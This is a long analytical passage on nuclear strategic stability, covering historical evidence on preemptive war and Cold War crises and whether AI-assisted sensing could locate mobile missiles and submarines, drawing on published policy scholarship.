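American officials most often use the narrow meaning, though loosely. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review used "stability" and related words 49 times in its main text without defining them. Most of these uses concerned measures such as cutting land-based missiles to one warhead each, which officials said would reduce the incentive to strike first.

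Russian officials define stability more broadly. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov insisted that further nuclear cuts would have to take account of missile defences, long-range conventional weapons and imbalances in conventional forces. Missile defences and precise conventional weapons fit the narrow meaning, because Russia fears they could threaten its ability to retaliate. The balance of tanks and troops fits it less well. After the Shenzhen summit, Ryabkov similarly said it would be rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons alone now that new types of weapon had appeared.

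Chinese experts have debated whether strategic stability applies to their country's relations with the United States. Many Chinese writers treat balance and symmetry as part of it, so two countries with very unequal power cannot have it. Schelling's idea does not require equality, only that enough weapons survive on each side. Even so, Chinese officials regularly call for disarmament that promotes "international strategic stability".

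These differences affect negotiations. An American proposal to cap missiles might satisfy the narrow definition but leave out the conventional weapons that most worry Moscow. A Chinese official might see equal limits as unfair before the two arsenals are equal. Governments also have an interest in choosing a definition that makes their rival's strengths subject to negotiation but not their own.

Acton would use the term "strategic stability" only for a relationship in which neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its forces because the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He sees crisis instability and arms-race instability as effects of the same fear over different lengths of time. A frightened government may fire within minutes, disperse its weapons within hours, move missiles abroad within months, or build new ones over several years.

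His definition explains why secure weapons usually help with both problems. Crisis stability and arms-race stability can still conflict, because a government may make its forces less vulnerable by building more missiles. The build-up counts as arms-race instability while it lasts, but it can leave both countries less tempted to strike first once it ends. The rival may also respond before then, and a crisis could come while one side's new weapons are ready and the other's are not.

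### Did each side build because the other did?

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave the best-known account of the arms race in a September 1967 speech. He said that whatever either superpower intended, its nuclear build-up would trigger a reaction from the other, and he called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". If he was right, a country that gives up a threatening weapon may avoid facing a new one.

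Some decisions fit this account. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that American officials had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. Acton thinks this helped prompt him to send missiles to Cuba and authorise a large build-up of long-range weapons. American engineers developed multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences.

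But the United States kept installing multiple warheads after the ABM Treaty limited those defences. Missile numbers do not closely follow McNamara's pattern either. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967, while the Soviet Union overtook it within a few years and continued building. Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that American officials had repeatedly underestimated future Soviet missile numbers during the 1960s, which would count against the idea that exaggerated fears drove the whole competition.

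The Pentagon commissioned its own classified study, *History of the Strategic Arms Competition, 1945–1972*, completed in 1981. In it, the historian Ernest May and the political scientists John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe concluded that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had developed its forces only in direct and immediate reaction to the other. That finding still allows for slower reactions, mixed with military rivalries and political pressures inside each country.

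The Soviet build-up of the late 1960s may have been a delayed response to the earlier American lead, as a defender of McNamara could argue. But if the delay can be any length, almost any new missile can count as a reaction to something. The theory is more convincing when records connect a particular decision to a particular fear, as they do for Khrushchev in 1962, than when the only evidence is that both arsenals grew.

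Treaty texts are weaker evidence of this kind, because negotiators choose wording that both governments can accept for different reasons. Procurement records show what a government paid for, but its reasons can be just as unclear. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that the US Air Force may need land for silos under a revised construction plan for Sentinel, its next intercontinental missile. The new silos could simply replace old ones, but a rival might worry that the old ones would remain available for more missiles. An official who wanted that option could defend the purchase on engineering grounds.

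Acton reaches a similar judgement about China. He thinks fear for the survival of its weapons may be an important reason for its nuclear build-up, but he does not think the available information can separate that motive from bureaucratic interests. Purchases are better evidence of such fear when a government gives up something valuable to protect its weapons. Nuclear-armed states have given up accuracy and payload for mobile missiles and submarines, which is good evidence that they worry about losing their weapons in a first strike. It does not show how their leaders would act if they thought one was coming.

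## What the history of wars and crises shows

States have rarely gone to war mainly because they thought they were about to be attacked. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three such cases: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in 1967. He called a war preemptive if it broke out primarily because the attacker expected to be attacked soon.

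The Chinese case comes close to what Schelling feared. China's leaders believed that American troops advancing to the Yalu River, on the border with North Korea, would go on to attack China. Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, thinks the Americans almost certainly would not have done so. If he is right, China fought the United States to prevent an attack that would not have happened.

Using a different method, Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, found a much higher figure for a broader category, preemptive and preventive wars combined. He used databases of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997, and counted a war in this category when a state that was content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate was 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The databases do not record how imminent a threat was, so Lindley could not separate the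 two kinds. Most of his cases could be preventive, so his estimate does not contradict Reiter's count.

Lindley also found that these attackers had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, a much weaker side gains little by striking first. But Lindley's measure of power includes population and steel production as well as military strength, and a state that is weak on this measure may still hope that surprise will make up the difference.

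Reiter's count is good evidence against the claim that fear of attack is a common cause of war. It is weaker evidence against Acton's more modest claim that this fear makes an existing quarrel more dangerous, because Reiter's definition excludes wars in which fear was only a contributing cause. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) found only mixed support in European history for Robert Jervis's broader argument that wars are more likely when attacking is easy and effective.

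### Israel's attack in 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert, told United Nations peacekeepers to leave and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within a few hours.

This is the only preemptive war that Betts clearly approves of. He thinks the closure of the strait and the threats from Arab leaders were about as strong as circumstantial evidence of a coming attack gets. Israel also had two reasons not to wait. Its territory was so small that an Arab offensive might have cut it apart. And it had to call up its reservists to match the Arab armies, which took so many workers from their jobs that it could not stay mobilised for long without risking economic collapse.

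Israeli leaders later questioned whether Egypt had been about to attack in 1967. Yitzhak Rabin, the army's chief of staff at the time, told *Le Monde* in 1968 that he did not believe President Nasser had wanted war. Menachem Begin, who had been in the cabinet that approved Israel's attack, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove Nasser was about to strike, and that Israel had decided to attack him. But Michael Oren's history *Six Days of War* (2002) describes an Egyptian plan for an offensive in late May, which Nasser called off.

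The war can still count as preemptive if Israeli leaders sincerely expected an attack, since Reiter's definition depends on what the attacker believed. But the cost of keeping the reservists mobilised pushed Israel to act soon, even if Egypt intended to do nothing. So even in the clearest case on Reiter's list, the attacker had a motive besides the fear of being struck first.

Six years later, Israel had better evidence that it was about to be attacked, but it did not strike first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, its leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff asked for permission to launch an air strike, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she thought Israel would lose American support if it fired first. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. A state can be nearly certain that it is about to be attacked and still decide that striking first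 would do too much political damage.

### Planning a first strike over Berlin

For nuclear rivals, the evidence is what their leaders planned and feared. In 1961 American officials considered a nuclear first strike in some detail. Khrushchev had been threatening West Berlin since 1958. The city lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, and Western troops could not have held it against the surrounding Soviet and East German forces. If the Soviets destroyed a Western convoy on the road to Berlin, President Kennedy would have had to accept defeat or consider using nuclear weapons.

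The existing American war plan called for an all-out attack that might kill more than half the Soviet population. On 5 September Carl Kaysen, a member of the White House national security staff, proposed an alternative, which Fred Kaplan describes in *JFK's First-Strike Plan* (2001). A few dozen bombers would fly in low and hit 88 aiming points at Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. Kaysen estimated the attack might kill between half a million and a million Soviet citizens. He thought the attack had a fair chance of success, though he admitted the range of possible outcomes was wide.

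Kennedy asked his commanders whether they could achieve surprise if the United States wanted to go from a local fight to general war. At a meeting on 20 September, General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, said the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was at its greatest and would stay high for the next year. He added that the United States should strike first if general nuclear war was inevitable.

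Power's argument closely resembles Schelling's model, but Kaysen's reasons were different. His plan was for use if war had already begun over Berlin, and it was attractive because Soviet forces were so vulnerable. American intelligence estimated that month that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States probably had as large a first-strike advantage as any country has held over a nuclear-armed rival, and Kennedy did not use it, so a large advantage does not lead to attack by itself. But Kennedy did not think war was inevitable, so Power's condition for striking first was never met.

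In his July 1961 memo, Schelling had instead advised using any nuclear weapons selectively, to frighten Moscow. He doubted that Soviet leaders would believe a threat of all-out war over Berlin. He saw no point in using nuclear weapons to win the local battle, because the fighting would soon either stop or become general war. "Destroying the target is incidental to the message," he wrote. National security adviser McGeorge Bundy noted that the memo had made a deep impression on the president.

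Gavin finds little in Schelling's plan that would have made the crisis more stable. Soviet leaders might have taken a single explosion on their territory for the start of a full attack and fired everything they had. A president who foresaw this would have had a strong reason to launch a massive attack first, so the plan could have created the fear of surprise attack that Schelling's theory was supposed to prevent.

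### The war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders worried that the United States was preparing a first strike. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced a worldwide intelligence programme to look for signs of one. It was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said the instructions included counting the lighted windows at government buildings at night and watching for unusual blood drives. He said officers sent in alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them.

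The KGB also had a computer model meant to warn when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in a secret 1990 review, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, which the government declassified in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic information. It gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and treated a Soviet score of 60 as the minimum for safety. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

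This was a poor measure of the danger. A country with 45 per cent of its rival's overall power may still have hundreds of missiles that would survive an attack. A model like this can make leaders feel vulnerable even though their ability to retaliate has hardly changed.

Each side also feared the other's first-strike forces, which were weaker than it thought. *Strategic Stability in the Cold War* (Yost 2011) cites Soviet estimates that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal. At the same time, many American experts worried about a "window of vulnerability", in which Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. Pavel Podvig, who studied the papers of a Soviet official, found that Soviet missiles had barely gained this ability by 1991, a decade after American intelligence said they had.

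In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. US-Soviet relations were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September. American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and Soviet officials feared they could reach Moscow in minutes. According to American documents released in 2021, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert during the exercise, and some loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer for the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response.

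The 1990 review concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without realising it. It praised the officers who had held back but noted that they had acted on instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets were. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official at the time, later wrote that the review had found American intelligence too confident that the Soviet alarm was propaganda.

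Other historians think this account exaggerates the danger. Gordon Barrass, whom Yost quotes, writes that NATO commanders gave the simulated order to fire at dawn on 11 November and that Soviet military intelligence "did not flinch", because it knew it was watching an exercise. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles argues from Eastern European archives that RYaN was still being set up in 1983 and that Soviet leaders never seriously expected an attack that November.

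The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The records support claims that some Soviet officials were truly afraid and that some air units prepared for nuclear war, but they do not show that anyone in the Soviet leadership was close to ordering a preemptive attack. Few Soviet documents are available, so historians often cannot check what former officials say they remember.

### Did the theory rest on bad history?

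Schelling and his colleagues feared that surprise attacks, accidents, local fights that spread, or arms races could start wars. Gavin thinks these fears came partly from a simplistic reading of the past. He finds little evidence that such military pressures, rather than political decisions, have been a main cause of modern wars.

Gavin points out that Pearl Harbor, the strategists' standard example of an attack out of nowhere, followed American demands that Japan leave its alliance with Germany, give up its conquests in Southeast Asia and withdraw from China. Both governments understood that these demands made war very likely. American officials were surprised by the target, since they had thought the Philippines more likely, but not by the war itself. Gavin compares the demands to ordering the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe in the late 1950s while cutting off resources it needed to survive.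 Following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, he also attributes the outbreak of war in 1914 to deliberate political choices rather than to mobilisation plans that ran out of control.

Gavin explains well why Japan and the United States went to war, but vulnerable weapons are still a problem under his account. Japan's leaders chose to begin the war by attacking a fleet gathered in one harbour because surprise offered a large military advantage. Gavin's history is a better objection to planning for attacks that come without any prior dispute.

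Jervis had made a similar criticism at the end of the Cold War in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. He found it hard to name even one war that both sides would have wanted to call off immediately after it began. He thought arms controllers had paid too little attention to how leaders value a future at peace. A government that expects to do well in peacetime may hold back despite a large first-strike advantage, while one that expects to decline may attack even if the advantage is small.

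But Jervis did not reject the theory. He could not see how an enormously destructive war would start unless at least one side thought it was inevitable and preferred to strike first. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the history of conventional wars. Leaders have often started those because they hoped to gain something, and it is much harder to see what a government could hope to gain from a nuclear war. So even if fear rarely causes wars in general, it may be one of the likelier causes of a nuclear war.

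### Stability and the manipulation of risk

Gavin's other main criticism is that Schelling wanted two conflicting things. In *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling and Halperin recommended reassuring a rival that it was safe from attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* and *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explained how a government could get its way by deliberately raising the risk of a war that neither side could control. Trachtenberg found the same tension in most strategists of the period. They thought all-out war had become absurd, but also wanted to threaten it for purposes well beyond deterring a nuclear attack.

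The American government also pursued both aims. It had promised to defend Western Europe against larger Soviet armies, and it wanted West Germany to contribute troops without acquiring nuclear weapons. For the Germans to accept this, it had to convince them that it would use its own nuclear weapons first if necessary. Gavin argues that this pushed American strategy towards counterforce and preemption. If both superpowers were completely secure against a first strike, the promise to risk American cities for German ones would be harder to believe.

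Jervis offers a partial solution. Even when neither side can disarm the other, a threat to fight a limited war can still be frightening because a small clash may get out of hand. A government can therefore protect its allies without being able to destroy Soviet missiles. But this works only if some danger remains. Jervis expected that if leaders came to think confrontations were safe, they would provoke more of them and take bolder risks during them. Making weapons more secure can reduce the chance that any particular crisis ends in nuclear war, but it may also increase the number of crises.

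Gavin thinks the Berlin dispute ended because of a political bargain. By 1963 the United States had committed to keeping West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had stopped pressing its demands over West Berlin. The two countries reached this understanding while the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Their relations got worse in the 1970s, after they signed treaties that accepted mutual vulnerability. Gavin does not blame the treaties for this, but he uses the sequence to argue that a stable military balance does not produce good relations.

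He also describes how little the technical standard could settle. In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile aimed at Western Europe. Soviet officials could defend it with the Americans' own criteria because it was mobile, but its deployment helped bring on the last great superpower confrontation of the Cold War.

### Did the models help to keep the peace?

Yost doubts that American models of stability did much to prevent a war. These models rested on the assumption that Soviet leaders shared the American view of deterrence or would come to share it. Interviews with former Soviet officials suggest otherwise. John Hines and his colleagues found that Soviet strategists did not want both countries to remain vulnerable. They thought the balance would be safest if the Soviet Union were clearly ahead.

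Soviet spending was consistent with this. The CIA estimated that in 1974 the Soviet Union's programmes for defending itself against nuclear attack would have cost almost eight times what the United States spent on its own. American officials thought the SS-18, a large Soviet missile with many warheads, was the most destabilising weapon in existence, but Soviet negotiators said it was stabilising because it discouraged others from attacking.

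The models had some influence in Washington. In 1970 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that he had cancelled work that might have made American warheads more accurate. He wanted to show that the United States did not intend to take away the Soviet ability to retaliate. But Gavin notes that after the 1972 treaties the United States spent enormous sums on weapons suited to attacking Soviet forces, such as the MX and Trident D-5 missiles.

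American officials also found the idea useful in negotiations. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used "strategic stability" to shift the nuclear balance in its favour in the talks that led to the START I treaty of 1991, and that the treaty was a victory for the American definition. Kerry Kartchner, whose study of the negotiations Yost relies on, thought the treaty was a compromise between two views that the sides never reconciled. Either way, the signed treaty is weak evidence that Soviet leaders had accepted the American theory.

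Yost thinks two other things did more to prevent war. The superpowers were so much stronger than everyone else that no general war could begin without them, and both were terrified of nuclear war. He quotes a Soviet general's account of a 1972 exercise in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had to press a button to launch a simulated attack. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister several times whether it was really only an exercise. Yost also points out that the United States had at least nine times as many deliverable warheads as the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully.

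But Soviet leaders had reason to be afraid only because American weapons could reach them, and those weapons could deter them even if they did not accept American ideas about such weapons. Yost allows that secure forces may have contributed to peace from the late 1960s onwards. What he presents is strong evidence against the belief that both sides had to adopt the same doctrine and build similar forces, but much weaker evidence against the simpler claim that a first strike is less tempting when it cannot prevent retaliation.

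### Why preemption may be rare

A supporter of stability theory can reply that preemptive attacks have been rare because governments worked to prevent them. Governments put missiles on submarines and in hardened silos, and they became more careful to avoid crises. Jervis noted in 1991 that the superpowers had gone more than 25 years without a major crisis, longer than the main rivals had stayed at peace during most of the pre-nuclear era.

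This reply cannot explain the whole record, since most of the wars Reiter counted predate nuclear weapons. Betts gives the more general reason that governments can rarely tell whether a rival's military preparations are meant for attack or defence, and a government that starts a war is certain to suffer the harms of war, while the enemy might never have attacked. Moral objections may matter too. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that a strong aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States never exploited its early nuclear monopoly. Betts reports that some prominent people, including the secretary of the navy, nonetheless supported a preventive attack on the Soviet Union.

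Reiter's figures also show only how many wars were preemptive. What matters in a crisis is how often states attack when striking first is a large advantage and an enemy attack seems close. The databases Lindley used list about 2,300 military disputes since 1816 but do not record how many met both conditions. If ten did, three preemptive wars would mean that states attacked 30 per cent of the time, but if 300 did, the rate would be 1 per cent.

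The nuclear record is even harder to interpret. Yost names four occasions in the Cold War when some observers thought a war between the superpowers was possible. If each had carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one on all four occasions would still have been 41 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from these four peaceful outcomes whether the balance was very safe or dangerous.

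A successful preemptive attack can also destroy the evidence needed to judge it. After Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June 1967, nobody could find out what Egypt would have done that summer. Governments also have an interest in describing their attacks as defensive, and Betts notes that they usually believe that description.

Why leaders held back in past crises matters for judging new weapons. If they mainly feared the political consequences of attacking first or could not be sure what their rivals intended, better ways of finding missiles might change little. If they held back because they could not destroy enough of the enemy's weapons, better ways of finding missiles would remove one of the reasons for restraint, and the long absence of preemptive nuclear war would be a poor guide to the future.

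## Can AI find mobile missiles and submarines?

The United States found and followed hidden Soviet weapons more often than most outside experts thought possible. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green, reconstructs this history from declassified documents, official histories and officials' recollections. It argues that strategists overstate the difficulty of targeting submarines and mobile missiles when they treat it as almost impossible. AI could make these weapons easier to find by searching far more data than human analysts can, and by helping engineers build better and cheaper sensors.

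### What the United States could find in the Cold War

Experts had underestimated American intelligence before. Intelligence officers had interviewed more than 300,000 people who returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and the air force used their reports to choose targets. Yet in the 1950s many RAND strategists assumed that the United States did not know where the Soviet bomber bases were. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who knew about the intelligence work, complained in 1960 that his colleagues had made RAND look like "a set of babes in the woods".

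Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with a network of underwater microphones called the Sound Surveillance System. The system used a deep layer of the ocean in which sound travels unusually far. Warmer water above the layer bends sound down and higher pressure below bends it back up, so the sound stays trapped and loses little strength.

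The microphones could detect a submarine hundreds of miles away but could not pinpoint it. Aircraft and American attack submarines used these detections to decide where to search, and an attack submarine could then follow a Soviet boat, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with boats they were trailing.

The Soviet navy adapted in the 1970s with Delta-class submarines, whose longer-range missiles let them stay close to home, where Soviet ships protected them and the water was too shallow for the deep sound layer. The Americans responded by towing long lines of microphones behind ships and, reportedly, by tapping Soviet naval cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said the US Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew which were at sea.

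Mobile missiles were a newer problem. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, in 1985, and in July of that year President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons. According to a history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the mobile missile force.

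An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and the crews talked to one another by radio. Satellites could trace a transmission only to an area several kilometres across, but analysts who had learned which forest clearing a code name referred to could locate the launcher much more precisely. The Pentagon also planned a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but the Cold War ended before it entered service.

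The evidence about submarines is fairly strong, because it includes collisions and commanders' testimony, but the evidence about mobile missiles is much weaker. Censors removed both pages of the NSA history that describe the agency's work against the missiles. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, points out how often Long and Green have to use words such as "likely" and "could have".

Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Long and Green think this is a poor comparison. American analysts had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, Iraqi crews received orders by landline or courier instead of radio, and aircraft with conventional bombs need a more exact location than a nuclear missile does. A nuclear-armed state could also rely on landlines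 and couriers, but its leaders would have trouble getting an order to the crews quickly, or would have to authorise them in advance to fire.

### The case for a new era of counterforce

In 2017, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the broader argument that more accurate weapons are defeating hardened silos and better sensors are defeating concealment. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* summarises their longer article, *The New Era of Counterforce*.

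By one estimate, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos and they failed independently, on average about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and two at the 2017 rate.

Greater accuracy also solves an old problem for the attacker, which is that a warhead that misses its silo may still explode close enough to destroy or deflect the next one. If none miss, the attacker can send several to each silo to make up for any that fail in flight, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*.

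For mobile missiles, *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) reports Lieber and Press's calculations of how much of North Korea's road network American sensors could see. Twenty radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of the roads on up to 50 passes a day. Eight drones, four outside North Korean airspace and four inside it, could keep about 97 per cent of the roads under constant watch.

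Loss has objected that seeing a road is different from recognising a launcher on it. Suppose that North Korea had 20 launchers on its roads and each had a 97 per cent chance of being in view. All 20 would be in view only 54 per cent of the time. If software then recognised 95 per cent of the launchers it saw, the chance of finding all 20 would drop below 20 per cent.

North Korea is also an unusually easy case, because it is small and has weak air defences. Ludvik notes that Lieber and Press accept, in a footnote, that their results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. They also had to rely on Cold War evidence for their argument about submarines, because information about modern ones is secret.

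### Watching the roads from space

Ordinary camera satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur together over land about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. A satellite network could have photographed all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that even continuous photography would not seriously threaten a large country's nuclear forces.

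Radar works at night and through cloud. A synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses as the satellite moves and combines the echoes, which gives it the sharpness of a much larger antenna. Another kind of radar detects moving vehicles by the slight change their motion makes to the frequency of the echo. This is hard from space because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars moving at only 8 kilometres an hour.

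Constant radar coverage used to be too expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a network of 21 military satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. The network could have imaged a given area at a resolution of one metre only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

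The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but by Fetter and Sankaran's measure, each can search only about a hundredth as much area as one of the satellites in the 2007 study. Matching one of those older satellites would take about a hundred of ICEYE's, for $500 million to $1 billion, so searching the same area costs between half as much and about the same as it did with the older satellite. However, many small satellites can pass over the same road far more often, and Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

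The time between passes matters because launchers move. The 21 SkySat camera satellites operated by the company Planet photograph a given place about six times a day, or once every four hours on average. A launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be 200 kilometres away by the next photograph. With 50 passes a day, as in Lieber and Press's calculation, the average gap is 29 minutes and the launcher could travel 24 kilometres.

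### Where a launcher can go in half an hour

Even if a satellite spots a launcher, a missile needs time to reach it. If the missile's flight takes 30 minutes, a launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 25 kilometres in any direction in that time. The launcher could then be anywhere in a circle of about 1,960 square kilometres (π × 25²).

The area grows with the square of the time, so shorter delays and faster weapons shrink it a great deal. Long and Green cite a 1988 analysis that found new procedures could cut the time needed to re-aim ten American missiles to just under 12 minutes. A submarine near the target's coast could strike much sooner. In the AI Frontiers magazine article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

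| Situation | Time since the last useful sighting | Distance the launcher could travel | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes to re-aim, then a 30-minute flight | 42 minutes | 35 km | 3,850 km² |
| Immediate launch, 30-minute flight | 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,960 km² |
| Immediate launch, 10-minute flight | 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 220 km² |
| Steerable weapon, updated until 2 minutes before it arrives | 2 minutes | 1.7 km | 9 km² |

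Suppose one warhead can destroy a launcher within three kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres. Covering the whole circle that the launcher could have reached during a 30-minute missile flight would take about 70 warheads, even without overlap between the explosions. After a ten-minute flight, it would take about eight.

Confining the launcher to roads reduces the number of warheads needed much further. The SS-25 and its launcher weighed more than 100 tons and could use only certain roads. If the launcher stays on one road with no junctions, after 30 minutes it must be on a 50-kilometre stretch, which nine warheads would cover. Each junction adds more road to cover and so raises the number of warheads needed.

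Live tracking is less helpful if the attacker cannot re-aim its missile in flight. It is more useful for guiding an aircraft or a steerable weapon, and for showing when a launcher has stopped. A launcher's crew can respond by driving faster, since going from 50 to 70 kilometres an hour roughly doubles the area the launcher could be in when the missile arrives. The defender can also use decoys. If each launcher has nine decoys that the attacker cannot tell apart from it, the attacker needs ten times as many warheads.

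### Telling a launcher from a truck

AI could contribute most to the search for mobile missiles by sorting through images. American satellites and drones already collect more images than human analysts can examine, and software can check every vehicle in them. Finding launchers this way is difficult because trucks far outnumber them.

Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 large vehicles. Software that labelled every vehicle "not a launcher" would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but useless, because it would find no launchers. Loss points out that training on few real launchers can push a system towards this answer. Now suppose the software recognises 99 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for launchers. It would find 99 launchers but also wrongly report 999 other vehicles.

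Combining different sensors can remove most of these errors. If a radio-listening system had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both systems to agree would leave only about ten false reports. But it would also reduce the launchers found from 99 to 98, which is a serious drawback for an attacker that has to find every one. Schelling's alarms involved the same trade-off.

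The errors may not be independent either, because the defender can try to fool several sensors at once. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile designed to look like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from hundreds of thousands of similar vehicles. They add that the defender could also use generative AI to produce large numbers of fake radio transmissions.

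Loss doubted in 2019 that AI would ever be reliable enough for a disarming strike. He argued that software could not infer a vehicle's purpose from its appearance, and that no single algorithm performs best on every problem. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so his first objection is weaker now. The second was never strong, because an attacker only needs software that is good at finding launchers.

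His remaining point is that nobody can test even good software against an enemy's wartime deception without starting the war. An army may keep its best decoys and disguises out of sight in peacetime, so software that works perfectly in exercises could still fail on the day of an attack.

### Listening for submarines

Seawater blocks nearly all radio waves, including radar, so submarine hunters rely mainly on sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, but the pulse can also alert the submarine's crew to the search.

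AI can help to separate a submarine's faint, steady hum from the noise of ships, storms and whales, and to compare recordings from thousands of microphones. But it still needs enough signal. If the background noise is random, a hum ten times weaker takes about 100 times as long to pick out. A search that took one minute would instead take an hour and 40 minutes, and by then the submarine may have moved away.

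Quieter submarines also shrink the area each microphone can cover. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, a submarine that makes a hundredth of the noise is detectable at only a tenth of the distance. A microphone with a range of ten kilometres covers 314 square kilometres, so about 3,200 of them could cover a million square kilometres of ocean. If a quieter submarine cut that range to one kilometre, it would take about 320,000. By the same rule, each microphone would cover a larger area if AI allowed it to detect much weaker sounds.

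Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine by the small distortion its steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. This distortion fades with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive can detect the same submarine from only ten times as far away. Rocks, waves and solar activity also disturb the field. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes long-running efforts to use AI to separate a hull's signal from this background. AI may also help scientists discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

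Experts disagree about whether satellites could find submarines. Pimpale notes that a moving submarine can leave a wake on the surface that radar can detect in some conditions, and suggests a large network of radar satellites. Fetter and Sankaran are much more doubtful. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if it were already aimed at the right place, but radar images are about ten times coarser when they cover a wide area. They write that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would produce no detectable waves. A missile submarine on patrol can move slowly, so more satellites would not solve this problem.

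Pimpale also proposes satellites that send laser pulses into the sea, which could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. But water absorbs light quickly. If half the light disappeared every 20 metres, a pulse travelling 200 metres down and back would keep only about a millionth of its strength. A submarine could also dive deeper or stay under cloud.

Because satellites would see a submarine only occasionally, Pimpale thinks underwater drones would have to follow it. Better AI could let them navigate and search without human control, but their speed and endurance would still be limited. The power a drone needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so one that could cruise for 100 days at 2 knots would last about 19 hours at 10 knots, while a nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months.

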